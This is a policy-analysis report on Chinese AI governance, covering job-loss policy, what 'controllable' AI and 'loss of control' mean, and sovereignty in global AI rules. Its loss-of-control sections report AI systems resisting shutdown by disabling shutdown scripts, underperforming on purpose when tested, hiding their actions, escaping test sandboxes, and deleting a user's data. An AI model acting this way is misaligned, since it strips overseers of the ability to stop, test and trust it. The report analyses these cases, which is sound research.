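Graduates are particularly exposed because generative AI can do much of the office work they are trained for, and they make up about 70 percent of unemployed young people, according to the South China Morning Post. Anxiety about jobs extends well beyond graduates. Lawfare cites a 2025 central bank survey in which people's view of the job market was the worst on record.

The party also treats the anxiety as a problem in itself. Sheehan quotes a state newspaper headline that AI must be controllable and "Technological Anxiety Must Also be Controllable". The article urged technology companies not to exaggerate what AI can do, and told online platforms to stop promoting the message that people who don't use AI will be left behind. This links the fear of job losses to the older concern with public opinion, and officials can respond by calming people as well as protecting jobs.

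### From the AI+ plan to the employment-first plan

The State Council (2025) published the AI+ plan in August 2025. It set a target for more than 70 percent of the relevant users to adopt AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. In one short passage, it also told officials to steer innovation towards work that creates jobs and to soften the effects on employment.

Translators disagree about a clause in that passage. Sheehan reads it as an order to strengthen "employment risk assessments related to AI applications", which would mean examining how AI affects jobs. CSET translates it as an order to strengthen "the application of AI in employment risk assessment", which would mean using AI to predict unemployment. The Chinese phrase is a string of nouns that allows both readings. The State Council's guidelines of October 2026 support Sheehan's reading, because they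 use the same phrase and then explain that officials should assess how AI applications affect employment.

An employment risk assessment is an estimate of the jobs that an AI application may remove, change or create. Sheehan at first assumed that nobody would carry the idea out. But a couple of months after the AI+ plan, a standards group finalised a national standard with guidance on assessing the employment risks of generative AI applications. The guidance is general and voluntary, but it could become stricter over time, as the labelling rules did.

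Provincial officials and government economists took up the subject in the same months. Hunan province included employment risk assessments in its AI+ plan in October 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*. Geopolitechs also translates a November 2025 article by Gong Piming, a researcher at an institute under the NDRC, who wrote that employment is "directly linked to economic and social stability". He warned that generative AI threatens white-collar workers as well as manual ones, and that China's early-warning systems for such risks were still weak. His article is better evidence of a stability motive than the stock phrases in official plans, because he explains how he thinks job losses would cause trouble and what the state lacks to prevent it.

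The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030), of March 2026, contains one brief instruction to officials to address the effects on employment of new technologies such as AI and of "changes in the external environment". The quoted words are a common official phrase for trade and political tension abroad.

The employment-first plan, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026), followed in June with much more detail. It opens by linking employment to the country's lasting order and stability, and its "bottom line" is avoiding large-scale unemployment. Reuters reports that the State Council pledged to stabilise jobs in labour-intensive sectors such as textiles, light manufacturing and construction. According to Caixin Global, officials must also assess how major policies and projects affect employment, and use the results when approving investment.

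Unlike the plan before it, the June plan has no target for new urban jobs. The earlier target was more than 55 million over five years, and China had reached it by August 2025. The omission is weak evidence that planners expect AI to destroy jobs, because China's ageing population needs fewer new jobs and the government still set a one-year target of more than 12 million for 2026. The June plan also keeps a ceiling of 5.5 percent on average urban unemployment. The ceiling is arguably more useful to a government worried about unrest, since a country can meet a target for new jobs while losing even more existing ones.

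Much of the AI part of the plan was still an intention. The Next Web's *China’s new five-year plan makes tracking AI’s hit to jobs* notes that the plan proposes studying measures far more often than setting them up, using phrases such as "researches the establishment of" for a monitoring system and "explores" for other measures.

### Rulings against replacing workers with AI

Arbitrators and judges responded to AI job losses before the planners did. ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* describes a case in which a technology company eliminated an employee's position because AI could do the work. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after "a material change in the objective circumstances" on which it was based, and the company argued that automation was such a change. The arbitrator disagreed because a material change must be unforeseeable and come from something like a natural disaster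 or a new government policy, while adopting AI was the company's own business decision. The company had to pay 791,815 yuan, about $114,000.

A court reached a similar result in a case it publicised on 28 April 2026. It found that the company's reasons did not amount to downsizing or operational difficulty and did not make it impossible to continue the contract. In a separate statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the court said that companies cannot dismiss employees or cut their pay unilaterally because of technological progress.

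Beijing's labour bureau highlighted the arbitration case, and a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua endorsed the reasoning, so the position probably has support beyond one tribunal. That position protects only workers who already have a contract and are willing to bring a claim. Sheehan doubted that many would dare, but a friend told him that such claims are common and that workers use them successfully. He guesses that the authorities see the rulings as a temporary way to slow the transition.

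### The guidelines of October 2026

On 23 October 2026 the General Office of the State Council made public its most detailed policy on AI and jobs so far. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) counts 18 tasks in six areas:

- creating jobs with AI
- introducing AI in ways that preserve employment
- training workers
- improving employment services
- protecting workers' rights and social security
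- monitoring and responding to job losses

*China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) points out that the guidelines shift attention from helping people after layoffs to limiting layoffs in advance. Yicai's *国办：拓展新兴领域人工智能就业新空间* (2026) prints the full Chinese text, which shows how binding each measure is.

| Measure | What the State Council asks for | Force |
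|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment in fields with controlled market access | Assess employment risk while reviewing projects that may cost many jobs | Instruction to officials |
| Risk assessment in other fields | Assess projects in light of actual conditions | Left to officials' discretion |
| AI in labour-intensive industries | Handle the scope, intensity and pace of adoption with caution | Instruction without limits or penalties |
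| Advance notice and help with finding new work | Companies should provide both during large-scale adoption | Voluntary |
| Unemployment buffer period | Companies should explore setting one up | Voluntary, with no set length |
| Unemployment insurance | Pay eligible people in full and on time | Existing entitlement |
| Large-scale unemployment | Add AI to the existing response system and prepare plans | Instruction to officials |

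The compulsory assessment applies only to projects that could cause large job losses in fields where the state controls who may enter the market. A robotaxi company that needs a permit to operate in a city would probably qualify, so the rule suits a dispute like the one in Wuhan. Most companies that replace office staff with software need no permit, so officials would have no permit review in which to require an assessment.

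"Slower adoption" also overstates the measure on labour-intensive industries. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) translates it as "carefully managing the scope, pace, and intensity" of AI's use. The State Council sets no quota, names no industry and gives no official the power to refuse its use. It also wants AI introduced first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, which would speed up adoption in those jobs.

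The buffer period is the newest and least defined idea. It presumably means that a company would keep affected workers on for a time while they look for other work. The guidelines do not specify who would pay. They offer financial support for AI companies and for firms that create jobs, but contain no new fund for people who lose their jobs to AI.

Xi's views may explain part of that gap. Sheehan points to a 2021 speech in which Xi attacked "welfarism" and said that generous benefits in Latin America had produced "a group of lazy people". Some Chinese economists want more support for workers. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, Cai recommends better social welfare and reform of the household registration system, which ties many public services to a person's official place of residence. The guidelines go a little way in this direction by encouraging gig workers to join pension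 schemes and expanding trials of injury insurance for them. But a government reluctant to compensate people who lose their jobs has more reason to slow job losses and make employers bear the cost.

Two other instructions show the concern for stability more plainly than the buffer period does. The State Council tells officials to respond jointly to AI-related "labour relations risks" (in practice, disputes between workers and employers) and to report major matters to the party leadership. It puts the labour ministry and the NDRC in charge of coordination and names no role for the CAC, which dominates the content rules.

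### How the rules would affect a call centre

A hypothetical company that employs 400 people to answer customers' calls would need only about 100 if it bought an AI system that could handle three-quarters of the calls.

The company can probably install the system without a government assessment, because an existing call centre does not usually need permission to change its software. The company could use the national standard to estimate that 300 jobs will disappear, some of the other 100 will change, and maintaining the system will create a few new ones. Local officials might ask for this estimate, particularly if they are subsidising the project. They could also remind the company that call centres are labour-intensive and urge it to go slowly.

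Next the company decides whether to give notice and a buffer period. If each employee costs 8,000 yuan a month, keeping 300 people for three months costs 7.2 million yuan. A competitor that skips the buffer saves that money, so a voluntary scheme puts the companies that follow it at a disadvantage. Officials can press a large or state-owned company to provide the buffer, but they have less influence over thousands of small ones.

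The rulings make it risky to dismiss the 300 employees one by one on the ground that AI has replaced them. The Labour Contract Law has a separate procedure for collective redundancies, and major technological innovation is one of the permitted grounds. The company would have to try changing the employees' contracts first, consult the union or staff, and report its plan to the labour authorities, which gives officials a chance to object before a large layoff becomes public. The company could also offer severance pay to employees who agree to leave.

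The company may not need to dismiss anyone. Suppose 30 percent of the staff leave each year, as people often do in this kind of work. If the company stops hiring, it will have 280 employees after one year, 196 after two and 137 after three. Workers will have no dismissals to challenge, and officials will see no mass layoff. This hurts the people who would have filled the vacant jobs, many of whom are young. The rulings therefore protect workers who already have jobs, a group with low unemployment, but do little for young people, whose unemployment worries the government most. They may even hurt young people, because a company that expects trouble when it dismisses staff has another reason not to hire.

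Workers who lose their jobs can claim unemployment insurance if they have contributed to it, and officials are supposed to offer them training and job placements. If many call centres in one city automate at once, the authorities can treat the losses as a risk of large-scale unemployment.

### Job losses in China's foreign policy

Within China, official descriptions of AI's effect on jobs have become franker. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, in 2024, said vaguely that AI was "transforming traditional views on employment". Version 2.0, in September 2025, warned of "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor" and said that labour was losing value relative to capital, technology and data. Sheehan regards this as a major change. Both versions list employment among the risks of AI, alongside risks that China does discuss with other governments.

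China's foreign-policy texts say much less about jobs. The AI+ plan discusses employment under "people's livelihoods and well-being", but its section on global cooperation does not mention jobs. That section promises open-source technology, help for developing countries and a central role for the United Nations, and proposes that countries respond jointly to the risks of AI applications. Xi's keynote speech on AI in July 2026 does not mention job losses either.

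One reason may be that labour law and local officials can help a taxi driver in Wuhan, while diplomacy can do little. China also presents AI to developing countries as a source of growth, and warnings about unemployment would make that offer less attractive. Either motive would explain the omission, so the texts alone cannot show which matters more. Some people close to the party do see an international side to the problem. According to Yicai Global, Wang Song, a lecturer at the Central Party School, listed stronger global cooperation on governance among his suggestions for handling AI's effects on work. He made these suggestions at a forum and was not announcing policy.

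### Whether job fears give China a reason to slow AI

The economist Eswar Prasad, quoted by Fortune, expects AI to raise productivity but says it could also severely disrupt employment, with "a detrimental effect on social stability". If mass unemployment threatens the party's rule, and more capable AI can replace more workers faster, Chinese leaders would seem to have their own reason to want slower progress. They might then welcome an international agreement to limit the most capable models, even if they cared little about the dangers that worry foreign safety researchers.

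This argument is flawed because building a model and using it are separate decisions. No one loses a job to a new model until employers use it, and Chinese officials can influence when that happens by delaying a permit, talking to a state-owned company or backing a worker in arbitration. All the measures since 2025 apply to how AI is used, and none limits a model's capabilities or the computing power used to train it. The October guidelines even tell officials to carry out the AI+ plan "in depth" and to support AI companies and open-source projects.

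In *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* (2025), Cai Fang goes further than the guidelines by proposing to influence the technology itself. He wants law and policy to steer developers away from innovating in order to replace workers. This would change the direction of AI development, though AI could still advance as fast as before.

Slowing frontier AI development could also lead to job losses, because China could lose exports if foreign manufacturers had better AI than Chinese ones. Sheehan thinks China's dominance of many supply chains may let its companies keep workers they no longer need, at least for a while. That would make it easier to slow AI adoption at home, but China could lose that dominance if foreign companies gained a technological lead.

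A more persuasive version of the argument relies on competition between countries. Chinese leaders may want to give workers time to adapt, but fear falling behind if only China slows down. An agreement that also slowed the United States would give them that time with less risk of falling behind. Chinese officials may have reasoned this way, but the public documents contain no sign of it. Fear of falling behind could equally make them suspect that Washington would cheat.

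The case for slowing development would become stronger if controls on adoption failed, and they might well fail. The notice and buffer measures are voluntary, hiring freezes are hard to detect, and any company can download an open-weight model and run it without telling anyone. If unemployment then rose sharply, officials would probably first try binding limits on layoffs, more public jobs or, despite Xi's objections, more generous benefits. All of these would help Chinese workers sooner than a treaty on frontier models. Job fears would appear to influence China's position abroad if its negotiators raised employment in AI safety talks, or if an official document proposed limiting what models can do to protect jobs.

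## What China means by controllable AI and loss of control

Chinese officials want AI to be "controllable" (*kekong*). The word can mean that people will be able to switch off a dangerous system, and a foreign government could easily take it as a promise of that. It can also mean that the party can stop a chatbot from spreading dissent, that hackers cannot take over a system, or that a foreign supplier cannot cut off the chips a system runs on. Two governments could therefore sign a text about controllable AI while sharing only one of these aims.

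### Four senses of "controllable"

In DigiChina's *Forum* on a July 2026 speech by Xi, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, lists three possible meanings of "control" in Chinese AI policy: political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. A fourth possible meaning is people's ability to direct and stop a system.

Political control is about how AI affects what people in China believe and do. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists "ideological security" among the things AI-generated content can threaten, and the content rules for chatbots are largely meant to protect it. Developers treat these rules as a business risk. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* reports that when the Chinese developer Zhipu AI filed to list its shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors that regulators might not always find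 it compliant.

In the cybersecurity sense, a system is controllable if attackers cannot corrupt it, steal it or take it over. Li (2026), in *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*, quotes Wei Tao, a vice-president of the financial technology company Ant Group, who thinks about AI agents in this way. He finds agents clever but childish and very easy to mislead, so he does not worry about how wicked they might be. Attackers can reach agents through the databases and tools the agents use.

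TC260 also counts dependence on foreign suppliers as a safety risk. In both its 2024 framework and its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), it accuses certain countries of using export controls to disrupt the global AI supply chain, which could leave users without chips or software. Both texts classify this as an "inherent" safety risk of AI, although it comes from other governments' trade policy, not from how a model behaves.

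The fourth sense is the closest to what AI safety researchers mean. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point to an appendix in the 2025 version of the framework (version 2.0). The appendix calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that people make the final decision.

An official can call for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI without specifying which sense he means. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, used the slogan in a 2025 essay. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organisation, took this as a sign that he was concerned about loss of control. The slogan is weak evidence of that, because Xi was already using it in 2018. In September 2026 Chen wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure, according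 to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). This warning fits the cybersecurity sense better than the fourth one.

### Loss of control in Chinese and international usage

Loss of control (*shikong*) means that AI systems act beyond people's ability to direct, correct or stop them. International researchers use the term in much the same way, but usually with a theory of why it might happen. They worry about alignment, the problem of giving a system the goals its makers intend. A capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction, because it could not reach that goal if someone switched it off.

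Researchers now treat loss of control as a field of its own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, separates assessing loss-of-control risk from evaluating systems and studying their effects on society. Developers have taken up the subject too. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third version of Google DeepMind's safety rules for its most advanced models. Red Hot Cyber's *Towards AGI* (2025) reports that this version covers cases in which an AI ignores users' attempts to stop it.

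Chinese documents use "loss of control" more loosely. In the 2024 framework, one passage on it concerns AI in finance, energy or transport that malfunctions after misuse or an outside attack. Version 2.0 has a section on loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which can happen while the AI is working perfectly. Version 3.0 uses *shikong* (loss of control) for a single robot that malfunctions and disrupts the others in a warehouse or on a production line. How often a Chinese text mentions loss of control is therefore a poor measure of how much its drafters fear that AI will escape human control.

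### The frameworks of 2024 and 2025

TC260 first described such an escape in September 2024. It wrote that a future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. This risk was the last item in a section on ethical risks, after discrimination and changes to the traditional social order.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* found the framework's treatment of frontier risks substantial, but the drafters proposed little to address this one. Their technical measures for ethical risks were to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination, and to equip AI in key sectors with emergency controls. Elsewhere, they made a more demanding proposal to register AI systems once their computing and reasoning capacities passed "a certain threshold", which they did not specify.

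Version 2.0, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of the framework's guiding principles. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes the framework's warning that AI might make sudden "leaps" in intelligence, then gather resources, replicate itself and compete with humanity for control. Sheehan and Singer report that the drafters now proposed specific controls for extreme situations, including "circuit breakers" and "one-click control". Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists more ordinary tools in version 2.0, such as returning to an earlier version of a model during development and keeping logs once it is in operation.

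A circuit breaker would help with an agent that has started deleting the wrong files, but much less with the system the drafters warn about, because switching off one copy does not stop the others.

### Framework 3.0

TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework in Chinese and English on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual Cybersecurity Week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists universities and companies among the drafters, along with two bodies close to the regulator: a cyberspace research academy and the CAC's data and technology centre.

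The earlier versions described escape as something that might happen one day, but the preface to version 3.0 describes a process as already under way. It says that models and algorithms now show signs of learning and optimising on their own and of recursive self-improvement, so that AI development accelerates itself. It asks whether the speed and direction of that development will exceed what people can foresee and control, and says only that the question needs attention and vigilance.

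The drafters sort AI's risks into three classes:

- Inherent risks come from flaws in models, algorithms and data, and in the computing facilities that AI depends on.
- Application risks come from the use and misuse of AI, and include agents that exceed their permissions, robots that injure people and automated cyberattacks.
- Secondary risks are AI's effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, and also the possibility that AI escapes human control. (The English version sometimes calls these risks "derivative".)

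TC260 formally places escape in the third class, but it puts behaviour that could lead to escape in the first. Its list of flaws in current models includes made-up answers alongside taking system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding real abilities and refusing instructions. In two years, TC260 has gone from treating much of the problem as a future ethical question to treating it as a current engineering one.

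A box in the text gives examples from industry reports. Some models refused to shut down when users told them to, and changed or disabled the shutdown script to finish their task. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done. Another model, trying to improve its test score, broke out of its isolated environment and into a real outside system. The drafters name no company, but the last example matches the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The drafters conclude that such behaviour raises doubts about whether people can interrupt AI systems and whether safety tests still work.

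An appendix sets out a separate risk management framework for agents. Earlier in 2026, TC260 had already studied agents in a 90-page report that mapped 11 threats and proposed eight new standards, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. In May 2026, regulators issued joint opinions on agents that cover some of the same topics. In them, regulators ask developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and give users the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions, The Straits Times reports.

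The drafters list technical countermeasures for each class of risk and give separate guidelines to people who develop models, deploy applications, operate them and use them. They grade risks by an AI system's purpose, level of intelligence and scale of use, and want stronger measures for higher grades. Li Yangchun of the cyberspace academy, quoted in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), says companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and carry out spot checks. Regulators would also run "sandboxes", supervised trials in which companies can make and correct mistakes.

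Much of this testing does not exist yet. An official at the CAC's data and technology centre told CCTV News that China urgently needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safeguards.

Version 3.0 is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow. The drafters call promoting AI innovation the "first priority", and in the same sentence make preventing risks their starting point and ultimate goal. Version 1.0 gave innovation the same priority, so the phrase does not mean that safety has lost ground since 2024. Safety may have gained ground, because in 2024 the drafters promised timely action against threats to national security, the public interest and people's rights, and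 in 2026 they added threats to human survival and development.

### What Xi has said

In January 2026, Xi told a Politburo study session that new technology must not "spiral out of control". According to Arcesati in DigiChina, Xi was discussing future technologies in general, and he first publicly applied the phrase "loss of control" to AI in July. The Star, however, presents the January remark as being about AI.

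At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi asked countries to take "inherent and secondary risks" seriously and to set up laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI stays "always under human control" (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, official English text). Near the end he called for better measures "to forestall loss of control". He did not describe what a loss of control would look like or what would cause it.

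The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, draws a stronger claim from the speech. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that Xi "warned that AI could escape human control". That is a fair inference, but MIRI's supporting quotation joins the beginning of one sentence to the end of the next, leaving out words about making oversight and governance "precise and effective". The full passage could refer to runaway AI or to any failure by governments to keep AI in order.

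Other leaders have used similar language, usually to argue that control makes fast development possible. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to driving on a highway, where nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. In Shanghai, Xi used the image of a fine horse that gallops "with both speed and stability". Premier Li Qiang warned more bluntly in June 2026 that humanity could lose control if governments delayed regulation, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026).

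TC260 soon adopted Xi's language. In July he asked four "questions posed by our times", beginning with how to get along with thinking machines. In September TC260 offered in version 3.0 to help answer four "questions of the times", and it repeated his list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word. This repetition is weak evidence of what the drafters fear. Their examples of models that disable shutdown scripts are better evidence, because Xi's speech did not require them to include these.

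### The Cybersecurity Law and emergency planning

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is the first Chinese statute with a general provision on AI. It commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, and to strengthening ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes it mainly as a policy signal that creates no new duties for developers and does not address specific risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. Legal 500 rates it more highly, as a legal basis for later AI regulations. Those regulations could cover loss of control, but the law does not require them to.

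China also added AI to its emergency planning in 2025. The State Council's national emergency response plan listed it as a risk alongside pandemics and cyberattacks, and in September TC260 published guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents. Concordia AI notes that these guidelines don't explicitly address frontier risks. They could still be useful in a frontier AI incident, because officials would already have a procedure for deciding how serious it is.

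China may introduce stricter AI rules. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a news summary that draws partly on Bloomberg, reports that China is preparing safety standards for AI from development to use, partly out of concern that AI could escape human control. It gives no timetable.

### Whether leaders share researchers' worries

Arcesati finds it unclear, from Xi's speech and other signals, whether China's leaders worry about alignment as international researchers understand it. She thinks Xi's reference to "inherent" risks could hint at this worry, if he meant flaws in model design that might make AI behave unpredictably. But she also cites an essay that the party's main theory journal published the day before the speech. It suggests to her a wider idea of human control, which includes preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI.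 A society could lose this kind of control even if all its AI systems followed instructions.

The hint is weaker than it seems, because Chinese experts disagree about which risks are inherent. TC260 counts foreign export controls as inherent risks. Hu Xia, a scientist at the Shanghai AI Laboratory quoted by Li, uses "inherent" for problems such as made-up answers and opaque reasoning, and "derivative" for attacks and misuse. TC260 uses "derivative" for effects on society and escape from human control.

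Sheehan and Singer connect the worry about escape to the party's own position. One of the fears they find in version 2.0 is that AI "could escape human—and therefore the party's—control". On this reading, Chinese leaders can take loss of control seriously without accepting any theory of alignment. The party has spent decades making sure no organisation in China can act independently of it, so it has an obvious reason to object to AI that acts independently.

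This is plausible, but the framework does not show it. Technical bodies, universities and companies wrote version 2.0, so Sheehan and Singer are inferring the party's fears from a document that party leaders did not write. Sheehan and Singer also expect control of political content to remain prominent.

Some Chinese experts' accounts closely resemble those of foreign researchers. Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University, made what is essentially an alignment argument when he discussed the July break-in on state television in September 2026. As quoted in CCTV News' *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), he explained that AI learns unethical ways of solving problems from human examples online, and that developers have not done enough to teach it which ones are unacceptable. He said the agent did not mean to hurt anyone but chose unacceptable means, and he called this the real risk of AI.

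Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity specialist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an official explanation of version 2.0 that it must guard against runaway risks to human survival. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory said its purpose was to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity (Jiang quotes both men). Wang treats stability and survival as parts of one task, so his account doesn't support the view that China cares only about the party or that it has simply adopted foreign researchers' concerns.

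At a computing conference in October 2026, a speaker proposed four limits on AI, which Li reports as the "four nots". AI may plan but not rewrite its ultimate goals, improve itself but not approve its own evolution, and use resources and tools but not expand its own resources or permissions. All four limits concern the fourth sense of control, and none depends on what the AI says about politics.

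Experts fear loss of control, but officials have been slower to commit to a position on it. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted in late 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) could escape control, but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. A specialist interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* in May 2026 said that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but that officials "haven't made up their mind" about it. Both judgements predate the July break-in, which gave Chinese officials a real case to study.

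Even after the break-in, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed one in September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). The rejection may suggest that Chinese leaders did not expect AI to escape soon, but it could also reflect distrust of a proposal from an American company that was ahead of its Chinese rivals. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as usually seeing AI as "a powerful but governable technology". This view fits the official texts best, since they treat loss of control as a serious danger that monitoring, testing and emergency plans can manage.

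Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers a less flattering explanation in DigiChina. She argues that officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, but that as the models approach the frontier, China has more to gain by showing foreign customers and governments that it shares their concerns. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. The timing fits her account, but it would fit equally well if the government became worried when Chinese companies began to build models capable of causing trouble.

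### Three hard cases

The four senses look like one requirement because they usually appear together in official texts, but three cases show how they differ. In each case, the system is assumed to be Chinese and to run on Chinese chips, so it passes the domestic-technology test.

| Case | Political control | Cybersecurity | Human ability to direct and stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless chatbot criticises the party | Fails | Passes | Passes if the operator can correct it |
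| An obedient model helps a user build a weapon | Passes unless the weapon is for use against the state | Passes | The user has control, but the developer may not |
| An agent ignores a command to stop | Passes unless it disturbs the public | Fails if it takes access without permission | Fails |

Only the party would consider a chatbot that criticises it uncontrollable. Nobody has hacked the chatbot, and its operator can switch it off at any time, so most foreign researchers would see no loss of control. But if the developer trained it not to criticise the party, its failure to follow that instruction is a small alignment failure, whatever one thinks of the instruction. Developers can use similar methods to train a model to refuse questions about Tiananmen and requests for help making a bomb.

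Whether the weapon case counts as a loss of control depends on who is supposed to have control. The model does exactly what its user asks, so foreign researchers would normally call this misuse. In version 2.0's terms, it is a loss of control because dangerous knowledge has escaped control. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can close the user's account and retrain the model, but neither step affects a downloaded open-weight copy.

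Version 3.0 criticises closed models because their safety rules are opaque and users cannot adjust them. It also acknowledges that people can remove the safeguards from open models. China's open-weight models therefore make AI more controllable in one sense, by making users less dependent on foreign suppliers, but less controllable in another, because misuse is harder to stop.

When most researchers discuss loss of control, they have in mind an agent that ignores a stop command. Lesser versions of this have already happened in China. Xu Ke, a Tsinghua University professor quoted by Li, described a student who asked an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside an isolated test environment. The agent instead tried it on the student's work computer and deleted all the data. Using domestic technology does not prevent such incidents. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot,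 bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reports.

The political sense matters in this third case too, even if the agent never mentions politics. A model that recognises when it is being tested could give approved answers in the assessment before launch and different ones to the public. The party therefore cannot rely on its political controls unless developers can make models obey and evaluators can detect deception. Even a leadership that cared only about censorship would have a reason to support some of the research that foreign safety specialists want.

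If people lose control of AI, the party loses it as well, as Sheehan and Singer imply. But people can fully control an AI system that the party does not, such as an open-weight model that a dissident has retrained and runs on a laptop. That model is fully controllable in the fourth sense, because it follows every instruction and stops when its owner tells it to, but not in the first, because it is what the content rules are meant to prevent.

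## Sovereignty: China's proposals for global AI rules

A chatbot that criticises the Communist Party breaks the rules in China but not in most other countries. China responds to such differences by invoking sovereignty, the principle that each state sets its own rules for AI on its territory and decides what content is harmful. Most of China's proposals for global AI rules since 2023 include this principle. The same proposals call for shared work on safety, but it is unclear how many common rules the principle would allow.

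Sovereignty can also mean a country having its own chips, data and models, which is what European politicians usually mean by "technological sovereignty". Chinese diplomats use the word in both senses, often in the same paragraph.

### From cyber sovereignty to AI

In January 2010 Google announced that it would stop censoring its search results in China, and the US secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, gave a speech promoting internet freedom. That June the Chinese government declared in a white paper, *The Internet in China*, that the internet on Chinese territory was under Chinese sovereignty. In 2015 Xi told the World Internet Conference, an annual event that China hosts, that every country had the right to choose how to develop and regulate its internet. This idea became known as "cyber sovereignty", and the 2017 Cybersecurity Law lists it among the things it protects.

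China took a broader version of cyber sovereignty to the United Nations in July 2026. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' announcement, *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), presents "digital sovereignty" as the next step after cyber sovereignty. In the paper itself, *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), the ministry says every country has the right to choose its own path of AI development and its own AI products, and that "no country should be forced to take sides". Xi's 2015 speech mainly defended China's control over information, while the 2026 paper also defends other countries' freedom to buy Chinese technology.

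The principle protects censorship by making it a domestic matter. If each state decides what content is harmful, then China's ban on content that undermines "national unity and social stability" is an ordinary local law that foreign companies must obey to do business there, and a foreign government that objects is interfering in China's internal affairs. International human rights law conflicts with this reasoning because it gives people a right to free expression against their own governments. But China has never ratified the main treaty on that right, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which it signed in 1998.

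### What China's proposals ask for

Xi announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution that China had drafted on building AI capacity in developing countries. A year later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). In July 2026 the CAC proposed an initiative on AI agents, which CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026) describes as an invitation to cooperate and not a binding agreement, and the three earlier texts are not binding either.

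| Text | On each state's own rules and choices | On shared work |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | "respect other countries' national sovereignty and strictly abide by their laws" | "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" |
| UN capacity-building resolution (2024) | "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" | Mainly training and access to technology |
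| Global AI Governance Action Plan (2025) | "respecting national sovereignty" | "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment" |
| CAC initiative on AI agents (2026) | "respecting diverse governance models" | Common technical standards and safeguards |
| Position paper on cyber governance (2026) | "respect each other's digital sovereignty" | Global standards for testing large models |

The 2023 clause applies to anyone who supplies AI to another country. The Chinese version is stronger than the ministry's official English text because it also requires suppliers to accept the other country's legal jurisdiction, according to Wang's translation in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026).

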